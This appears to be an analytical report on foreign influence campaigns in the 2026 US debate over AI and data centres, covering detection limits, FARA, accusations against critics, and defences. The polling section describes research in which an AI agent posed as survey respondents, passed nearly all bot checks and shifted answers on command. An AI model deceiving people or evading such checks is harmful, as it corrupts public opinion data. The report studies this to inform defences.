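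A second check is more practical. If another equally accurate detector examines the 10,890 flagged accounts, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it will flag 810 of the covert accounts and about 100 of the genuine ones. Covert accounts will then make up 89 per cent of those still flagged, but 190 covert accounts will escape in total. Visokay and colleagues found that two detectors of different design did make independent mistakes on human-written pages. Both wrongly flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. However, two detectors from the same company tended to miss the same AI-written texts. Investigators therefore have good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, such as timing and login records, before they name anyone.

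### Hamilton 68

The best-known case of mislabelling is Hamilton 68, an online dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a Washington research group, launched in August 2017. It showed the subjects being promoted by about 600 Twitter accounts that its creators linked to Russian influence efforts. They kept the list of accounts secret, saying that Russia would otherwise change its methods.

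Their list included accounts that Russia probably controlled, pro-Russian users with loose or no ties to the government, and people who often repeated Russian themes, perhaps without knowing it. News organisations often called them all "Russian bots". In January 2018 they reported that such accounts were behind #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag demanding that Congress publish a Republican memo criticising the FBI.

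Twitter could see which accounts the dashboard was using. Internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023 show that Yoel Roth, a senior Twitter employee, reconstructed the list and found 644 accounts, 36 of them registered in Russia. He concluded that the dashboard was labeling ordinary right-leaning Americans as Russian and wanted Twitter to challenge it publicly, but the company did not. The alliance replied that it had always said that not all the accounts were Russian and that journalists had misread the list. Its replacement dashboard, launched in 2019, tracks the open accounts of diplomats and state media.

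Registration data cannot show how many of the 644 accounts Russia ran, since operators often register accounts in other countries. The dashboard would have produced false accusations however many Russia ran, because it treated agreement with a Russian message as a sign of Russian influence. A similar dashboard of accounts that repeat Chinese claims about data centres would now include many ordinary residents of Texas and Ohio.

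### Fake answers in opinion polls

Polls that measure domestic consensus may also be open to manipulation. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as an American of a given age, income and education. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. It made plausible spelling mistakes and usually declined tasks that few people could do.

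Westwood then instructed the agent, in one sentence, never to give answers that were negative towards China. The share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86 to 12 per cent. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls in the last week of the 2024 election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

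The same arithmetic applies to AI policy. If 51 per cent of 1,500 people in an online poll favour working with other countries on AI rules, adding 31 fake opponents would bring support just below half. Overturning a 66 per cent majority would take 481.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is far easier than staying in a company's panel, the pool of registered people from which it draws respondents. Panel companies check identities and devices and track each member's answers over time. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and each poll draws 1,500 of them at random. To get about 30 fakes into each poll, an operator would have to maintain 2,000 fake members undetected. One of the critics works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it. Westwood himself thinks that polls that recruit by random phone number or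 postal address are probably immune. AP-NORC recruits its panel mainly by address, so its finding that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too quickly should be hard to fake.

Estimates of how many survey respondents are already AI differ. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16 per cent at a 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

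*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) compared respondents on seven platforms with 211 people who took the survey in person. Of the in-person group, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five best checks. On the platforms, the rate ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent at Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers they had looked up. The psychologist Leib Litman had earlier found that many supposed survey bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the fee, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

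One agent always evaded detection by Zhang and colleagues. Its designer knew all the checks and could practise against them. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so the researchers doubt that fraudsters would use such an agent. A foreign state would not be trying to make money, and could complete 31 surveys for less than $200. The state's main difficulties would be learning the checks and getting its fake members into the sample.

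### Less data for outsiders

Most of what the public knows about influence campaigns comes from social media companies' own data, as Wanless noted in *On Disinformation* (2020), and researchers have since lost much of their access to that data. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and its new packages for large amounts of data started at about $42,000 a month. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement excludes most news organisations. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Most of the American government units that tracked foreign campaigns have also closed.

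This loss already affects the evidence. Dawkins and colleagues used tweets that researchers had collected before Twitter began charging for data access, and Schneider and colleagues relied on a list of accounts that Reddit published in 2018. Linvill could check part of X's claim about Chinese accounts only because his university had kept its own archive. Repeating the Twitter study by Eady and colleagues for an AI treaty would require both the posts that people saw and a list of the covert accounts, and few researchers could now obtain either.

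### What finding nothing proves

Lists of known campaigns include only those that someone caught, and clumsy operators are easier to catch. How reassuring an empty list is therefore depends on how likely investigators were to find a campaign if one existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state is running a given kind of campaign against AI restrictions. The table uses invented detection rates to show how likely that person should think such a campaign is after learning that nobody has found one.

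| Kind of campaign | Chance that investigators would have found it | Chance that it exists, if none is known |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of crude fake accounts on X | 90% | 9% |
| AI-run accounts with varied text and careful timing | 50% | 33% |
| Secret payments to real commentators or officials | 20% | 44% |

In the last row, the search has hardly changed the original estimate of 50 per cent. Actual detection rates are unknown, and are probably lower for AI restrictions than for data centres because few investigators have looked.

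Exposure can also take years. Reuters revealed the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines four years after it began, and revealed the CIA's fake accounts in China five years after Trump authorised them. AI restrictions became a major political issue in the United States only in 2026, so a campaign that started that year could easily remain hidden until 2030.

Opinion polls provide a partial check for influence campaigns, even those whose source stays secret. A campaign that had already turned large numbers of Americans against AI restrictions would show up as falling support for them. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent between early 2026 and the summer, so a hidden campaign with a large effect on national opinion is unlikely so far. The surveys provide little evidence about campaigns aimed at a few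 senators, and none about a campaign that a state is holding back until there is a treaty to attack.

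## What accusations of foreign influence do

Few people can check who is behind a message, so almost anyone can accuse a movement of serving a foreign state, and the movement will struggle to disprove it. In 2026 American politicians and investors made this accusation against opponents of data centres, and later against people who want to slow AI development.

### How the charge spread

In early June, the three Republicans who lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to FBI director Kash Patel and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who co-chair the president's council of science advisers. They wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI development, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They asked for a briefing by 18 June. E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s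 influence in data center opposition* reports that they based their case on funding ties, overlapping messages and similar opinions among foreign-linked and American groups.

On 10 June Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, for a full investigation. He granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs, but wrote that investigations had found that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of the nonprofits that Neville Roy Singham funds. Neither of the two sources cited in the letter's footnotes establishes this. The Bitcoin Policy Institute left the question of coordination to investigators, and the New York Times had traced the money to Singham, who made his fortune in software.

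The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that Cotton had "disclosed" a Chinese effort, and mentioned his access to the most sensitive American intelligence. The letter cites no intelligence. The claim grew as people repeated it:

| Who | What they said | What they offered as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Operators in China were testing messages, without meaningful breakout | Prompts it had read |
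| House committee leaders, June | Evidence "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns | Funding ties, similar messages and opinions |
| Cotton, June | A network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" is trying to manipulate policy and opinion | A think tank's report and a newspaper article from 2023 |
| TechNet, a technology trade association, June | Foreign actors are behind efforts to generate opposition | The House letter |
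| Donald Trump, September | A "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China | None |

By September the accusation was also being made against people who worry about AI's dangers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a viral post, and Elon Musk called it a psy-op (psychological operation), according to Siegel. Sacks pointed out that China has no "doomer" groups calling for a pause, and took this as a sign that the American ones were not genuine. This inference is weak because China's government does not let independent groups campaign against its policies, so their absence there is no evidence of who supports the American groups.

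On 14 September, Trump posted about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". In another post, he described people who say AI will destroy the world as revolutionaries for an evil cause. On 19 September, he wrote that the existing justice system could be used to look for "BAD". Klippenstein interprets this as a threat to critics, but Trump may have meant people who misuse AI.

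### What the Justice Department's notice requires

The Justice Department issued its notice on 16 September, two days after the first of these posts. It reminds "both citizens and noncitizens" of an existing duty to register with the government. The duty applies to anyone who acts "as an agent of any foreign power to carry out any public activity", including demonstrations meant to further that power's propaganda or other goals. Failure to register carries penalties of up to five years in prison. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026), which quotes these passages, notes that the text affirms the right to express opinions publicly and does not mention AI or data centres.

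The notice relies on two laws, FARA and Section 951, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. Section 951 covers only agents of foreign governments and officials, usually in cases that resemble espionage, and carries up to ten years in prison.

FARA's duty to register applies only to an "agent", meaning someone who acts at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign principal, or of someone whom that principal largely finances or controls. Sharing the principal's opinions is not enough. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* cites a case about the Irish People, a New York newspaper that supported Irish republicans, in which the court found that shared staff, shared offices and similar views did not make one party the other's agent. An Ohio resident who repeats a China Daily article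 about electricity prices at a rally therefore has no duty to register, but one who organises the rally on a Chinese official's instructions probably does.

Some critics of the notice left this condition out. Klippenstein wrote that anyone furthering a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government. A reader who believed this might stay away from a lawful protest, so the paraphrase could frighten people more than the notice itself.

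It is also unclear whether the notice was about AI. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treats it as an attack on people who oppose the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, by the lawyers Aaron and Hickey (2026), describes it as unusual. The notice's timing makes a connection with Trump's posts plausible, but its published wording doesn't confirm one.

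### What had followed by December

The foreign-agent cases the department announced later in the autumn concerned other matters. On 18 November it reported charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of surveilling a technology and defence company in Silicon Valley (Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026)). On 1 December a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September. The summary in the Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) mentions false statements to federal agents, but not AI or data centres.

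Prosecutors also halted their case against a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in return for expensive gifts, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*.

The department treats FARA investigations as confidential, so a lack of announcements does not mean it turned down Cotton's request. Congress can also apply pressure. Jason Smith, who chairs the House tax committee, asked the Treasury to examine tax-exempt groups, sought financial records from several nonprofits and warned that he might issue subpoenas, according to Particle.news' *House Republicans Seek Briefing on Alleged China Links to Anti–Data‑Center Campaigns*.

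### The case for investigating

Investigating concealed foreign money is legitimate. David Rivera, a former Republican congressman from Florida, took a $50 million contract connected with Venezuela's state oil company, and in May 2026 a jury convicted him over secret lobbying. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, see the Justice Department taking a more aggressive approach to such cases. The Chinese contractor did pose as American neighbours, and RT did secretly pay a company in Tennessee.

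Cotton's supporters can also argue that demanding proof before an investigation is circular, because a hidden payment is unlikely to be found without the power to compel people to hand over bank records. The German inquiry into Nord Stream 2's climate foundation had such powers and still ran into deleted emails and burned documents. By this argument, a senator who has grounds for suspicion but cannot settle the matter himself should refer it to the Justice Department, as Cotton did.

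His letter can be criticised for stating as fact what it asked to have investigated. It also misused the figure of $2 billion in foreign-linked grants by claiming that a "significant portion" went to groups driving the campaign against data centres, although nobody has shown how much did. He could have requested an investigation without making either claim.

### What the charge does to honest critics

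Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the American television programme *Shark Tank*, was promoting his own data centres when he linked protesters against one in Utah to China. He later said he had no evidence. Politicians may already have taken up the claim by then, since AIChief's *Republicans demand FBI investigate foreign role in data center backlash* reports that the House letter followed his public statements.

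The protesters these claims describe are often the accusers' own voters. Raw Story cites a Gallup finding that 63 per cent of Republicans oppose a data centre in their area, and *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans lead 55 per cent of the opposition. Brett Guthrie, who signed the House letter as chairman, represents a heavily Republican district in Kentucky where local officials are resisting data centres, according to *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026). Voters with ready access to their congressman can dismiss such a charge, but a small group that has to hire a lawyer and hand over its accounts may find that much harder, even if investigators find nothing.

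The Peace Information Center, an American group that campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, shows how much damage an unproven charge can do. In 1950 it collected signatures for the Stockholm Appeal, a petition from the Soviet-backed body that became the World Peace Council. The Justice Department demanded that the group register as a foreign agent. The group disbanded that October, but prosecutors still charged it and its officers, including its chairman, the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, then in his eighties.

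In *United States v. Peace Information Center* (1951), a federal judge rejected the defendants' argument that the law was unconstitutional. Another judge acquitted them at trial that November because, although the petition came from a Soviet front, prosecutors had not proved that the Americans who circulated it were acting for a foreign principal. The defendants' organisation had closed a year before the acquittal.

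Critics of AI also worry about surveillance. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have lobbied for months to let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. The companies have good reason to report real threats against their buildings. But if officials regard opposition to data centres as a foreign operation, they may collect information about people who have only attended a meeting.

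Nobody appears to have measured how many critics have gone quiet. Heatmap Pro's polls show that opposition as a whole had grown by August, after the accusations.

### What experiments show about accusations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling an AI safety movement foreign-backed reduces support for it. The closest evidence comes from research on elections. In 2020 the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published experiments in which Americans read about a foreign country intervening in a future presidential election. Tomz and Weeks varied which party the country helped and how, from open endorsements and threats to covert operations.

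Participants were more likely to condemn the intervention, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign country helped the other party than when it helped their own. Even mild interventions divided people this way, although neither party's supporters wanted a military response.

If people react the same way to an AI treaty, news that China backs the treaty's supporters would anger its opponents far more than its supporters. The news would change few supporters' minds but make the treaty more partisan. A false accusation could have the same effect as a true one, because the participants were reacting to a description of foreign interference and had seen none of the propaganda.

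Knowing that a message has foreign backing does not necessarily make it less persuasive. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found in a 2021 study that reading or watching material from RT made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want their country to withdraw from its role as a cooperative world leader. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the Russian government financed RT. Calling an argument about electricity bills "Chinese" may therefore fail to discredit it, because people can dislike the messenger and still find the point convincing.

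Accusations also fit what people already want to believe. In a 2021 study, Harry Yaojun Yan and colleagues asked Americans to tell Twitter bots from human users. Republicans tended to mistake conservative bots for people, while Democrats tended to mistake conservative people for bots.

Politicians can win back some support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation, according to experiments with more than 15,000 Americans that Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno reported in 2024. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. Dismissing a protest as foreign is a different claim, but it gives politicians a similar way to avoid answering the complaint.

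### Undisclosed money at home

Some of the hidden money in the American AI debate comes from domestic sources. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz of Wired reported on Build American AI, a nonprofit connected to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC's backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

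According to People's Daily Online, whose account of the article is detailed but hostile, a marketing firm offered influencers about $5,000 for each TikTok video. The first videos praised American AI, and later ones presented China's progress as a danger to jobs, children and personal data. One sample script had the speaker say they had "just learned" that China was trying to beat the United States, and end with "I'm Team USA!" Some influencers did not reveal who was paying them.

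This was undisclosed advertising rather than foreign influence, since no foreign state directed it. Federal election rules do not generally require influencers to say that a political group has paid them, so the nondisclosure may have been legal. It still makes foreign campaigns harder to notice, because once viewers and platforms are used to paid political videos with no named sponsor, a similar one that a foreign state pays for through an intermediary will attract little attention.

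The opposite accusation is that rich donors have manufactured the AI safety movement. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and critics suspected that leading companies would benefit from the rules the movement wanted. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports AI regulation.

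These donors are American, and Open Philanthropy published its grants, but a voter may still want to know who pays the people advising a senator. The House letter blurred the distinction between foreign and domestic money. Grant County Beat's *PTF report spurs congressional calls for FBI investigation into foreign donors* reports that the letter asked the FBI about "billionaire-backed activism" as well as foreign influence. The phrase comes from a campaign by Power The Future, which promotes the American energy industry and accuses national organisations of disguising their work as local protest. Counter-intelligence agents should not investigate lawful American donations to either side.

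### The mirror image in China

Chinese commentators made the opposite accusation, that American calls for AI safety are a scheme to hold China back. On 30 August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster argued that American efforts to restrain other countries' "dangerous capabilities" would not seem sincere while American companies escaped real scrutiny at home. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the Global Times said the proposal had a "hidden agenda" and was really meant to curb China's AI development. Siegel reports both statements, and also that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" when a journalist asked about Amodei.

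The spokesperson said this on 14 September, the same day Trump wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. Both governments were therefore casting suspicion on calls for restraint, each concerned that its rival would gain an advantage.

Chinese outlets mostly described things American officials and companies do openly, such as restricting chip exports, while the American accusation concerned hidden sponsorship. Amodei had in fact asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. But both sides grouped separate activities into one campaign. Cotton's letter of 10 June listed Singham's nonprofits, foreign-funded charities and Sanders's panel as evidence of a single campaign. The same day, People's Daily Online described Build American AI's videos, an intelligence assessment and congressional hearings as parts of one official campaign, but offered no evidence that the government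 had coordinated them.

### Why two suspicions make agreement harder

Mutual suspicion makes it harder for the American and Chinese governments to learn anything from each other's offers. Suppose an American official thinks there is an even chance that China would honour a limit on training AI systems. The official also believes that China would propose such a limit 80 per cent of the time if it meant to comply and 20 per cent of the time if it meant to cheat. A Chinese proposal then raises the official's estimate that China would comply from 50 to 80 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

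Now suppose the official becomes convinced that Beijing spreads calls for restraint to slow its rivals. The official would then think China just as likely to propose a limit if it meant to cheat as if it didn't, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent. A Chinese official who thinks AI safety is an American scheme will discount an American proposal in the same way. Both governments could want the limit and still be unable to convince each other by saying so.

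A government would be more convincing if it took steps that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to take, such as admitting inspectors or limiting its own companies first. Such steps are hard to take when rivals at home can call them surrender to a foreign plot.

Suspicion also falls on people who carry ideas between the two countries. Cotton cited Sanders's discussion with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan as part of the case for an investigation, and described both men as Chinese government affiliates. Zeng does advise China's science ministry, which audiences should know. But a Chinese expert without official connections would have little influence on what Beijing accepts, so avoiding experts who have them would exclude the people most useful for negotiating an agreement.

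The August commentary from the Chinese broadcaster's account did at least identify something Washington could do. If American law put real restrictions on American AI companies, Chinese officials would have less reason to call American safety proposals insincere. Yet Sacks and others in the United States present those same restrictions as a gift to China.

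## Which defences work, and what they cost

Accusations of foreign influence harm sincere critics because accusers judge people by their opinions. Most serious defences target concealment instead, by making sponsors identify themselves or by removing accounts whose operators lie about who they are. Researchers have tested only a few of these defences, and several would have missed the campaigns that investigators found in 2026.

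### American disclosure law

FARA doesn't ban any speech, but registered agents must report their activities to the Justice Department every six months. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) explains that a foreign principal can be a government or party, but also almost any person or organisation based abroad, including a Swiss charity. An American citizen abroad can also qualify if their legal home is no longer in the United States. Neville Roy Singham, the American in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups, might therefore be a foreign principal whether or not Beijing directs him. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the groups act as his agents.

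The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has eight exemptions, one of which lets many lobbyists for foreign companies register under the looser Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, FARA registrations peaked at 916 in 1987 and fell sharply in the 1990s, and officials thought this exemption was probably a cause of the fall. Prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015.

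Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) picked up after Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, and FARA.us, a reference site on the law, lists four criminal cases from 2018. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, issued a memo telling prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, found no significant new prosecutions in 2025. Prosecutors cited the memo when they dropped foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman whom they had accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan. President Trump later pardoned him on the remaining charges. A foreign state that wanted to stop an AI treaty might well try to bribe a legislator, and the memo weakens FARA as a deterrent.

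According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), a presidential memorandum in September 2025 directed FBI-led task forces to pursue charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) against non-governmental organisations and others that support "domestic terrorism". As of May 2026, the law firm Saul Ewing knew of no such prosecution. In September 2026 the Justice Department issued a notice reminding the public of the duty to register under the act.

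In past cases, the law has worked slowly against people accused of hiding their work for foreign governments. In 2021 prosecutors charged Kaveh Afrasiabi, a political scientist who appeared on American television, with secretly working for Iran since 2007. He allegedly advised Iran's foreign minister to end all nuclear inspections in retaliation for an American air strike. He never stood trial, because President Biden pardoned him in a prisoner exchange. Registered agents can also hide some of their work. Barry Bennett registered as an agent of Qatar but did not disclose a $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia, which he ran through a separate company called Yemen Watch. He paid a $100,000 fine.

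A 2024 court ruling would also help a short campaign before a Senate vote. In *Attorney General v. Wynn*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a foreign agent's duty to register ends when the work ends. If a consultant secretly lobbied senators against a treaty for six weeks and then stopped, the Justice Department could no longer sue to make the consultant register, although it could bring criminal charges for five years if it could prove a wilful violation. A bipartisan bill would reverse the ruling. Another bill, which the Senate passed unanimously in December 2025, would make lobbyists name any foreign government that helps direct their work, but it has struggled in the House. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department plans to clarify how agents must label digital media, but also to widen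 the exemptions that corporations and law firms use.

How much a foreign-agent law restricts free speech depends on how close a link it requires between the agent and the foreign principal. At the 1951 trial of W. E. B. Du Bois's Peace Information Center, prosecutors argued that the principal need not even know it had an agent, according to FARA.us's *A Look Back*. Congress narrowed the definition of an agent in 1966, so the case would be much harder to bring today. But an investigation can still scare off a group's donors long before a court rules.

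### Registers in Britain, Australia and the American states

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme came into force on 1 July 2025. It covers work directed by a foreign state or certain state-controlled bodies, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, so it doesn't cover private foreign donors. Anyone who agrees to influence British politics for any foreign state must register within 28 days, and an informal favour can count as an agreement. An enhanced tier covers a much wider range of work for listed states and has a 10-day deadline. DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026) describes both tiers. The government initially listed Russia and Iran, but not China.

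Eight months later, the public register had 11 entries, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). The true total may be higher, because the government does not publish most enhanced-tier entries. For individuals who register, it generally publishes their full name, year of birth and town. This is a small burden for a paid lobbyist but a larger one for an exile or a student volunteer with relatives in the country concerned.

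Six American states have passed similar laws since 2025. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) received no registrations in the law's first six months, which could mean either that no hostile state pays anyone in Nebraska or that the people it pays ignore the law. Arkansas lets any person file a complaint, which gives a developer an easy way to harass a residents' group that opposes its data centre.

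Australia's register is older, and a parliamentary committee there noted "with concern" how few people had registered in six years and how little officials had done to enforce it (Australian Parliament). *Abject failure*, in The Conversation, argues that people secretly undermining Australian democracy are unlikely to volunteer the fact. The scheme did make two former prime ministers, Kevin Rudd and Tony Abbott, register international work that was mostly public already. The best argument for registers is that they give prosecutors an offence easier to prove than espionage, but Australia had not prosecuted anyone for that offence when *Abject failure* was published.

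### Agencies that expose campaigns

A government can publish what its investigators know about a campaign before the campaign has had its full effect. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials called it fake, and about a day after it appeared, US intelligence agencies and the FBI attributed it to Russia. Nobody measured how many voters changed their minds, but such speed would matter in the last days before a treaty vote.

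The United States has since closed most of the units that could do this. The South China Morning Post's *US Justice Department ends criminal enforcement of foreign influence law* covers one of them.

| Unit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
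| The State Department office that replaced the Global Engagement Center | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, intelligence agencies | Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb its work |

Supporters of the closures complained, with reason, that the Global Engagement Center had given $100,000 to a British group that separately rated American news sites for advertisers and put several conservative ones among the riskiest. Rubio accused the successor office of helping to censor Americans. But the closures also left the public without an official body to check the findings of OpenAI, X, Alethea and the Bitcoin Policy Institute in the 2026 debate about data centres.

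France has a narrower model. Viginum, an agency under the prime minister's office since 2021, tracks foreign digital interference using publicly accessible data, and an outside ethics committee reviews its work. In February 2024 it exposed 193 websites of the Pravda network. This warned journalists and AI companies but did not stop the network, which went on to publish millions of articles a year. French law also limits Viginum to campaigns that spread clearly inaccurate or misleading claims, which might exclude the Chinese contractor that used fake Americans to circulate true stories about electricity bills.

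Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how much harm a mistaken response to suspected foreign interference could do. That December, the country's constitutional court annulled the first round after the government declassified intelligence reports about a TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The reports described about 25,000 coordinated accounts and methods similar to Russia's. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream Romanian party had paid for part of the campaign. The annulment cancelled more than nine million votes based on documents that didn't settle who was responsible.

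The European Commission's Democracy Shield, presented in November 2025, would connect national agencies through a European Centre for Democratic Resilience. Governments can choose whether to take part, and there are no results yet.

### Duties on platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess whether their services endanger elections and public debate, and reduce the dangers they find. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law does not specify which opinions platforms should remove.

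Platforms have missed large campaigns under these rules. The research group AI Forensics reported in April 2024 that advertisements from a pro-Russian network had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany since August 2023, and that Meta had identified fewer than a fifth of the advertisements as political. The Commission opened a case against Meta within weeks, and one against TikTok that December over the Romanian election. Neither case shows that the law reduces foreign influence, but AI Forensics relied on a public library of advertisements that the law requires.

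Since October 2025 the law has also let approved researchers request data that platforms do not publish. They could use this data to produce a European version of the Twitter study by Eady and colleagues. American researchers have no equivalent right.

Labels on state media are a milder measure. After Twitter dropped them in April 2023, NewsGuard found that likes and reposts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets rose by 70 per cent over 90 days. Twitter also stopped limiting the spread of some state accounts that month, so removing the labels may explain only part of the rise.

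The main drawback is lost speech. Platforms that fear fines under the EU's Digital Services Act have reason to remove doubtful accounts, and when covert accounts are rare, most of the accounts a detector flags belong to real people. The law has also caused diplomatic friction. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most associated with it, from entering the country and accused him of censoring Americans. Allies that disagree this sharply about platforms would find it hard to defend an AI treaty together.

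### Labels on AI content

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and publishers of deepfakes to label them. The labelling rule also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can read. Providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

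The European Commission expects transparency rules to reduce the risk of "deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Experimental evidence is less encouraging. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans a persuasive message on public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, and nearly all of those who received a label believed the label. The message moved opinions by about 10 points whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. A label may help more against a chatbot posing as a neighbour, because the deception there is about who is speaking.

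Foreign operators can also ignore labelling laws, which leaves labels mainly on honest content. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, marking some false headlines as false made people less willing to share them, but raised their willingness to share unmarked false headlines from about 30 to 36 per cent. Readers used to AI labels may similarly assume that an unlabelled post comes from a person.

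### Bans by AI companies

AI companies can close an operator's account, publish what the operator asked the model to do, and pass the details to platforms. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including scammers and hackers as well as influence campaigns. Its reports are still the best public evidence about the data centre campaign. The drawbacks are that the company reads some of its users' conversations and that nobody outside it can check its decisions to ban accounts.

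Banned operators can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, and at least one has done so. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. It had earlier used OpenAI's models. Hanhijärvi found that Russia lacks the resources to build strong AI, so without open-weight models, bans might have hurt Russian operators more than Chinese ones. Bans still catch careless operators, but they inconvenience the others more than they limit what they can do.

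### Teaching manipulation techniques in advance

Psychological inoculation is a short lesson that shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later, whatever the subject. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested it in 2022 with 90-second videos on five techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made participants better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked 22,632 users a test question. Viewers recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than a control group.

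Each view of a video cost only about 5 cents, so showing one video once to all 260 million American adults would cost about $13 million. But the effect is short-lived. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found in five experiments with 11,759 people that the effects of text and video lessons could last a month, that those of games faded faster, and that a reminder helped. A government would therefore have to run the videos shortly before a ratification vote, when opponents would probably call them propaganda for the treaty.

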